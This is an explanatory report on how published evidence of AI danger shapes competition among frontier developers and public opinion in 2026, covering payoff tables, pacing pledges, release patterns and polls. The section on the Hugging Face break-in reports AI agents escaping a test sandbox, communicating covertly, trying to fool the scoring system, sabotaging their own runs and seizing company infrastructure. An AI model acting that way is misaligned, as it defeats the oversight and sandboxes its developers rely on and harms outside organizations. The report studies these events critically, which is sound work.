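# How reports of dangerous AI change public and industry attitudes, and what that does to competition between AI developers

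## Background: risk reports, competition and the question of pace

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete hard. Researchers, governments and the companies publish evidence that these systems are dangerous or may soon become so. The public reads this evidence, and so do rival companies. Some people at those companies conclude that the whole industry should slow down, while others conclude that a competitor has pulled ahead and they need to speed up.

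A risk report is any published test result, incident account, forecast or warning that an AI system is or may soon be dangerous. Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects if it takes more time or care than its rivals. Strong pressure favors racing, which means developing capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. The alternative is pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The heads of the leading companies endorsed pacing in September 2026.

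### Who competes, and for what

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Theaboundary is fuzzy, but California's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Secure Privacy, which writes about compliance for businesses, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the law's targets.

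The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices twice a year, starts with model performance instead when selecting companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, considered a public ranking of models in April 2026, continued investment and regional balance, and chose nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from Europe. DeepSeek was not at the frontier, with no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it in because of its sustained investment.

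AI developers compete most visibly for customers. Within eight days in July 2026, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX (which had merged with xAI) and the Chinese company Moonshot all released competitive models. SpaceX priced its Grok 4.5 at less than half of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* called this a price war and suggested there may eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three.

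Thinner profits matter because training is so expensive. By February, the cost of the race was pushing even the strongest companies toward the stock market, according to Gândul's *Cele mai mari companii din domeniul A.I. se pregătesc de testul suprem*, a Romanian account of reporting by Axios. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Skilled researchers and computing power are also scarce, so when one company secures them, fewer are left for the others. Companies compete for prestige as well, and *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) counts having the models "that simply score best on various tests" among the prizes.

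### Four kinds of risk report

Test results for dangerous capabilities come from developers, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and private evaluators that developers give access to their models. These capabilities are abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. The best-known example of 2026 is Anthropic's model Mythos, which in tests found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, at a cost that could fall below $50 per run.

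Incident accounts describe harm that has happened or nearly happened. Journalists, plaintiffs' lawyers, volunteers and sometimes the companies involved write them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than a thousand cases, from crashes of self-driving cars to leaks of personal data. Wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, are also incident accounts.

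Forecasts come mostly from academics and specialist forecasting groups. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's anonymous reasons and revising their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, though the damage threshold is much lower.

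The same experts rated competition between developers as equally severe on average (3.49 out of 5) and put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 16.6%. When they imagined a world with practical safeguards, their estimate for competition fell below 10%, while their estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%. These are averages of opinion, as Saeri and colleagues point out, and nobody has checked them against outcomes.

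The last kind is the warning, which may contain no new data. Campaigners and researchers issue warnings in open letters, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Insiders also issue them, including employees who have resigned and people who run the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026.

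### Why safety work costs speed

A company that wants a safe system has to test it, study how people might misuse it, and sometimes do new research before it can trust the results. It also has to be willing to delay a release or drop a project. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described these burdens and a larger one, the possible loss of first place. The company that comes first can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers.

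Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom, a pattern in which rivals cut safety in turn because each fears that the others will. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, developers struggle to measure it, and much of the harm falls on people who did not buy the product.

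The table shows the possible outcomes when two companies each choose between being careful and hurrying. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to company A and the second is its value to company B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the basic argument.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

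If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. So A does better by hurrying in either case, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone, even though both want more safety than they have.

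Askell and colleagues give the general condition for a company to choose care. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. Write *a* for the value of both being careful, *b* for being careful alone, *c* for hurrying alone and *d* for both hurrying. Care is the better choice when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

With the numbers above, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1. Hurrying is better by one point at every value of *p*, so trusting the rival more does not help unless the payoffs also change. Care becomes more attractive if mutual care is worth more (a higher *a*), being left behind hurts less (a higher *b*), getting ahead alone is worth less (a lower *c*), or mutual hurry looks worse (a lower *d*). These four changes and greater trust are the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify as helping rivals cooperate.

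The table may make the situation look bleaker than it is. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward or punish one another's conduct. They can also be more or less careful, while the table allows only two choices. A company can even benefit from coming second, because it learns from the leader's research and mistakes. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* goes further and rejects the premise that racing serves a racer's own interest, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. However, Askell and colleagues note that if progress is very fast, there may be few later chances to reward good behavior.

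### One report, two messages

A convincing risk report changes the payoffs in the table, and can change them in two directions at once. Suppose both companies come to believe that a hurried system endangers everybody, and that each of them will lose 2 points whichever one builds it. Hurrying alone is now worth 2, being left behind −2, and mutual hurry −1. A company now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, so it will choose care if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same (*p* > ½). Its choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the rival, which made no difference before.

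But the same report also describes what the system can do. If that makes getting ahead look 2 points more valuable, hurrying while the rival is careful is worth 4 again, and hurrying is the better choice whatever the rival does. The companies are back in the original trap, but each now expects −1 from it instead of 1.

The central problem is that a reader of a risk report learns both that something is dangerous and that it is possible and a rival has it. Mythos prompted both alarm and competitive interest. The Future of Life Institute describes leaders in finance, technology and government as alarmed by what such systems had already done. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July Musk said no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable" and that Anthropic would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon." Fable 5, the safeguarded successor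 to Mythos, had been released as a product in June, so the remark shows that a rival was following Anthropic's progress, but not that the risk findings were what impressed him.

The balance between the two messages probably depends on the kind of report. A competitor can learn almost nothing about specific developers' capabilities from an open letter about AI in general. A test result identifies the model and its owner, and may include the cost of the capability. Reports that AI is speeding up AI research are harder to classify. Hashim and colleagues wrote that in November 2026, a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development set off fears of catastrophe. A rival could read the same finding as evidence that Anthropic's lead was about to grow.

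The question predates all of these models. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They argued that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe the technology that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also held that a race makes precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality." Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, focused on companies' incentives. They thought that communicating risks was critical for getting developers interested in cooperation, and they warned that adversarial rhetoric could become self-fulfilling.

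Those two pieces of advice are hard to follow together. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations want to own it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* argues that racing, in turn, promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. If so, fewer risk reports will appear as competition intensifies.

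### Signs that pressure has changed

Company leaders talk about slowing down far more often than they do anything that loses them a lead. Five kinds of conduct are better evidence than their statements of whether they are willing to slow down.

| Sign | Pressure has fallen if | Pressure has risen if | A mere statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | Gaps between frontier models lengthen | Gaps shorten | "The industry should slow down" |
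| Time for testing | Outside tests finish before wide use, even inside the company | Tests shrink or come afterward | "We test rigorously" |
| Training runs | A company postpones a run it could start | Runs start as soon as chips are ready | "We would support a pause" |
| Binding commitments | Pledges gain fixed thresholds and outside enforcement | Companies weaken pledges or tie them to rivals' conduct | Endorsing a colleague's essay |
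| Spending | Safety gets a larger share of money and computing power | Its share shrinks | Announcing a future fund |

Product releases are an ambiguous sign of how fast frontier AI is advancing. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed Amodei's essay in September 2026. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* then listed the releases from around the start of October as two Claude models, a new ChatGPT interface and a Google workplace agent. These show that companies kept releasing products, but they are weak evidence of the pace at the frontier, because one of the Claude models was mainly a cheaper one and an interface is not a new capability. Quiet periods are just as ambiguous. Google delayed a Gemini model in July, reportedly because it performed poorly, and Siegler noticed a lull in August with no formal agreement behind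 it.

Release dates also don't show how widely a company's staff used a model before its release. The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies whether outside safety tests finished before or after staff began using a model widely. Five returned the survey, and their answers to this question included both "before" and "after." A company can therefore keep its public release schedule unchanged while its employees work with a model before outside safety tests are finished.

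The evidence on commitments is clearer and points to rising pressure. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems neared specified danger levels, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same finding. The institute has campaigned for a pause and is not a neutral judge, but others can easily check changes to a written pledge. The leaders' calls for restraint up to that summer applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms, and no company offered to stop first.

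Outsiders mostly see promises to spend on safety rather than the spending itself. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with resilience to AI risks as one core area. Better evidence would be how much of that money goes to safety work, and how that amount compares with what OpenAI spends on making its models more capable. A postponed training run would be the strongest evidence, because the company would be directly giving up capability, but outsiders can rarely see one unless the company tells them.

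## The test case of 2026: from an AI break-in to calls for a slowdown

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, and Anthropic said it had delayed its next large training run from November to January. Before that, OpenAI's systems had attacked another company in July, and the heads of four rival developers had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. These events are a messy test of whether a risk report can ease competition, because a lot else happened in the same months.

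### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could conduct cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual refusals to see their full ability. The agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for material to help them on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and reported it publicly. OpenAI then traced it to its own models.

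On August 26, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a much fuller account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to write to one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

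Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI had at first described the models as fixated on obtaining the test's solutions. It had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some agents spoiled their own chances of passing to collect information for the rest, and agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

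OpenAI set limits on this account. The three researchers had six days on the premises and looked mostly at the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the researchers said that any removal important to their conclusions was noted. METR took no payment. OpenAI's own report covered all two months of misbehavior in less depth. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important than the part the outsiders got to study.

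The disclosure gave rivals evidence of both risk and progress, because it showed a loss of control and revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, OpenAI said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had deactivated. OpenAI also put strict controls on its research computers and said they slowed its research, so the first reported slowdown was at the developer that had the accident.

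### The employees' letter

Within a week of the disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the count later passed 1,200. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. These tools could be used to slow the research later, but the letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

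The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior people at Google. Their letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, which is almost exactly the trap in the two-company table. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder now at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that others see the problem too, and everyone knows that everyone knows this. That could raise what Askell and colleagues call *p*, a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful.

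Any increase was probably small. The letter commits nobody to anything, and The Decoder found that the signatories disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because having a plan seemed better than panicking in a crisis.

The statement also never mentions the break-in; its stated concern is that AI may soon automate AI research. Two nonprofits helped to organize it, and collecting a thousand signatures at competing companies takes time, so work on it had probably begun before July 21. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did connect the break-in with slowing down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman said on July 28 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. OpenAI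 and Anthropic both issued statements in favor of being able to slow down, so two of the main competitors had accepted pacing in principle more than six weeks before the essay that made the idea famous.

### September 12

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

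Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to them, rather than treat it as OpenAI's failure or even as a reason to stay ahead of a careless rival. Anthropic could hardly have argued otherwise, given its own record. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, the company had disclosed that its models breached three organizations during tests, and on September 9 it reported a fourth.

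In the essay, Amodei also responds to an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He agreed with it in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught little about dangerous systems. Current models can do both, and Amodei argued that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk, while companies continued to train models.

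The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, partly because competition law may forbid such agreements.
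3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Only the first step was within Anthropic's power, and it does not slow AI development by itself. It lets others see whether a company keeps its promises, which would matter a great deal if the second step ever happened. Amodei also limited the second step, saying the United States could slow down only by as much as its lead over China.

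The rivals answered the same day. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied one hour after the essay, Altman after two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis, the cofounder of Google DeepMind, after nine hours.

| | Reply | What the reply committed the company to |
|---|---|---|
| **Musk** | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| **Altman** | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators, but no limit on speed |
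| **Hassabis** | Called the direction correct and said the details needed work | Nothing specific |

Musk's reply surprised many people who follow AI, but it had among the least substance. Altman went furthest, accepting evaluators and ruling out a stock market listing in 2026 because, he said, OpenAI had too much safety work to do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he added that the company need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety.

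That last remark matters because waiting for permission is the easiest way to agree with a slowdown and never carry one out. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made the same point more harshly that night. Berkowitz quotes him daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the call for a slowdown was either a bid to shape regulation in their favor or an election-season stunt.

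### Releases after the essay

Releases did not obviously slow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to the software blog Tech Trenches. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. There is less evidence about OpenAI, but ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models.

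Anthropic's two releases came 48 days apart, and Google released its four models within about five weeks. Judging by the gaps between releases, competitive pressure had not fallen by early December.

This sign lags, though, because a frontier model takes months to train and prepare. Most of the models released in the fall were under way before anyone endorsed pacing, and a slowdown that began in September would show up mainly in the releases of 2027. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result.

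### Time for testing

In late July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from the outside specialists who test models before release. Some had days to examine a model instead of the weeks they once had. Testers often shared a single connection and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arose because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side."

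The break-in happened during a test, which also raised the question of when models should be checked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argued that a model with bad aims can do harm during training or internal testing, so a check just before public release comes too late. Embedded evaluators partly address this because they can watch the whole process.

METR worked inside Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, compared with the six days evaluators had at OpenAI. But METR was studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research rather than testing a new model before release. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

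*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi and generally sympathetic to Amodei's proposals, concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice. The companies have let evaluators in, but they also have trade secrets to protect. The information that would best show whether a developer is keeping its word is often valuable to its rivals, so strong competition weakens the check that is supposed to make slowing down safe.

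Outsiders gained a better view of two companies, which is useful, but this doesn't show that the testers who complained in July regained their lost weeks of testing. There is still no evidence of more testing before release.

### Postponed training

The clearest change came in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if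 the work was not good enough by January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair if the delay is real, since a company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of that lead.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can know. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to prospective investors on October 26, listing it among the business risks in the prospectus for its stock listing. The shares began trading on November 19, and eleven days later an essay presented the same delay as an example of responsible conduct.

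The prospectus makes the announcement look stale but the delay more believable. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties, so the blog's author accepts that Anthropic did delay something. Companies also don't usually list a good deed as a risk to their revenue. The prospectus doesn't show whether Anthropic would really have been ready to start in November.

The same critic finds it odd that a six-week delay caused much more fuss than Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months, from February to June. But a developer that withholds a finished model from customers can still use it for its own research, whereas postponing pretraining delays the model itself and everything that depends on it.

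A better reason for caution about what the delay means is that it was partly meant to prevent theft of the weights, which also protects Anthropic's lead. A company that cared only about winning might also spend six weeks on security, though the alignment work is harder to explain by that motive.

OpenAI made a similar claim on the same day. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost." This too rests on the company's word. By contrast, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had publicly credited AI's help in improving AI for the latest advance in its Gemini models, Constantin notes.

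### Rules the companies set for themselves

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei called the wait an experiment and asked Congress to require a much longer one from every frontier developer.

The rule delays Anthropic's progress by less than 14 days, because its researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do the work that takes 14 ÷ 1.2, or about 11.7 days, with the new one, so the wait would set them back a little over two days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days. The rule therefore slows Anthropic more as self-improvement gets stronger, which is when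 Amodei most wants a slowdown, but at modest speed-ups it is closer to practice for a slowdown than an actual one.

Enforcement is again the weak point. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay names nobody to check the 14 days or publish a record of them. Amodei had in a sense conceded this in the essay, writing that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

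Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on November 30. They called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They also wanted developers to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They favored setting the thresholds by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

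OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. In the two-company table, this means raising *b*, the value of being careful while the rival hurries. But the proposal had no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. OpenAI did promise to publish its own progress in perplexity, despite the competitive sensitivity. These figures would help others judge the danger, and would also let every rival see how far ahead of or behind OpenAI it was.

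In the summer, the leaders had offered restraint only if their competitors stopped too. Anthropic's delay, its 14-day wait and the two companies' acceptance of evaluators were smaller than a pause and easy to withdraw, but they did not depend on anyone else, so each company could carry out its promises without first getting its competitors to agree.

### Staff and engineering time

Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in the months before November 30. Constantin reports that more than 100 others were then in the process of moving, including several of the most senior leaders of capability work. Skilled researchers are scarce, so Anthropic gives up more by moving them than by publishing an essay. The move points to lower pressure, but how much lower is hard to judge without knowing how many people stayed on the capability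 teams and how much computing power moved with the others.

In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive and used the engineers to secure its systems. The drive was temporary, which makes it weaker evidence than a permanent transfer, but it shows that the response to the break-in took people away from other work.

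By early December, releases showed no sign of a slowdown, and the evidence from testing was mixed. Training, commitments and staffing suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted some loss of speed, but outsiders cannot check most of the encouraging signs.

### What caused the change

The best-supported effect of the break-in is on OpenAI. The company tightened its controls within days, gave the incident as the reason, and said the controls slowed research. Altman also linked the incident to the pace of AI development on July 28, before the September essay and before the staff resignation that helped bring the subject into the news.

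The link is weaker for the other companies. Amodei named the incident as one of two reasons for the essay, but people do not always know what changed their minds, and chief executives have reasons to pick a vivid example. Anthropic also said that no security incident caused its delay in pretraining. Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, so the record shows at most that the break-in strengthened a case he was already making.

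The other stated reason, faster progress, is hard to separate from the first. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. More capable agents can both speed up research and break out of a test. Growing capability may therefore have caused both the break-in and the alarm about self-improvement. If so, some call for a slowdown might have come even without the break-in. The employees' letter makes this more plausible because its argument is entirely about automated research.

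Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* for the Council on Foreign Relations, offers two further explanations: an Anthropic report on attempts to use its models for biological weapons research, and the gradual accumulation of warnings and personal experience with AI. Berkowitz gives a political explanation. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators had learned that voters were worried, and the companies may have preferred a voluntary slowdown to one designed by someone else.

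The stock listings give AI companies reasons both to warn about their technology and to keep developing it quickly. A warning can make a company look both powerful and responsible, which helps when it is about to sell shares. But investors also pay for growth, and Martin considers the market a strong incentive against slowing down. OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing is consistent with sincere concern, though a company can have several reasons for waiting and mention only the most flattering one.

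Tech Trenches emphasizes that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly came close to product launches and financing events, though it concedes that this proves nothing about intent. The pattern is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had two major releases, a public prospectus and a stock market debut between September 12 and November 30. Of the 80 days in that period, 75 fall within two weeks of at least one of those four events, so Amodei would have met the same suspicion if he had published on almost any other day.

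It is more useful to compare companies. Google had access to the same reports about Hugging Face, the same essay and much of the same evidence about self-improvement. Hassabis endorsed the same direction, but the company then released four frontier models in about five weeks and credited self-improvement for its progress. Some of that reflects decisions made earlier in the year. Even so, the shared warning evidently did not lead every company that said it agreed to show the same public restraint.

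## How risk reports change what the public believes and wants

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of American adults had followed the news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown in September 2026. A risk report can change how likely people think serious harm is, how much attention they give it, and which policy they prefer. These can change separately. A person may have thought AI dangerous for years and only start paying attention after a break-in. Another may become more frightened and decide that their own country should build the technology first.

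### The polls of September 2026

Three polling teams asked Americans about the pace of AI within about two weeks of Amodei's essay. The Straits Times describes a poll by Reuters and Ipsos. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey by the London firm Public First for Politico. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents results from AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives some further figures from the AP-NORC poll.

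| Poll | Dates | Adults | What people had to judge | For slower | Against, or content with the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 | Whether to pause development to reduce risks or continue | 48% | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20 | 1,277 | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% | 13% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

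The answer choices probably explain much of the variation. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and about a third of people gave no opinion. Public First gave people a reason to continue. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Public First survey, describes the alternative to a pause as continuing to build more powerful models because they would greatly benefit humanity. In that survey, 31% opposed a pause, compared with the 13% who opposed a slowdown in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a pause is a stronger measure than a slowdown, but the 13% probably understates how many people could be persuaded against a slowdown.

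The AP-NORC figure is the highest, but it measures a judgment about speed rather than support for a policy. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a law to slow it.

Support for a pause is about as high in five other countries as in the United States. Public First put the same choice to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, and between 45% and 51% in each country preferred a pause.

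Public First also asked Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity. About 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze reported that more than half of people believed AI could wipe out humanity, which is accurate but easy to misread. One person may call a 1% chance a "moderate risk" and another a 30% chance, so these answers can't be compared with experts' probability estimates.

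### How much of this was new

Most Americans wanted slower AI development long before the break-in at Hugging Face. In the summer of 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast in May 2026, two months before the break-in became public. AP-NORC's September figure was lower, at 64%. Different pollsters reach different people, so the lower figure doesn't mean that worry fell, but it doesn't suggest a surge either.

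The public has also long feared losing control of AI. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) describes a poll taken within months of ChatGPT becoming popular. In August 2025, 67% of 4,446 adults expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). A report that AI agents had escaped from a test therefore matched what about two-thirds of the public already expected.

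The best way to detect a change in opinion is to ask the same question twice, as Reuters and Ipsos did in August and September 2026. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since they began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference between the two polls is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Even if the rise was real, it was small for a month in which the heads of several AI companies endorsed a slowdown.

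Public opinion had moved more before the summer's incidents, which may have added to the trend but did not start it. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, ending two years of gradual improvement.

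The larger change was in which political groups worry about AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a reversal between the parties in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence barely moved, at 46%.

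That reversal was complete before Amodei's essay. The presidency also passed during that time from a Democrat to a Republican who champions fast AI development, and many people may judge the technology partly by who promotes it. The partisan split persisted in the fall. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll of September 18–21.

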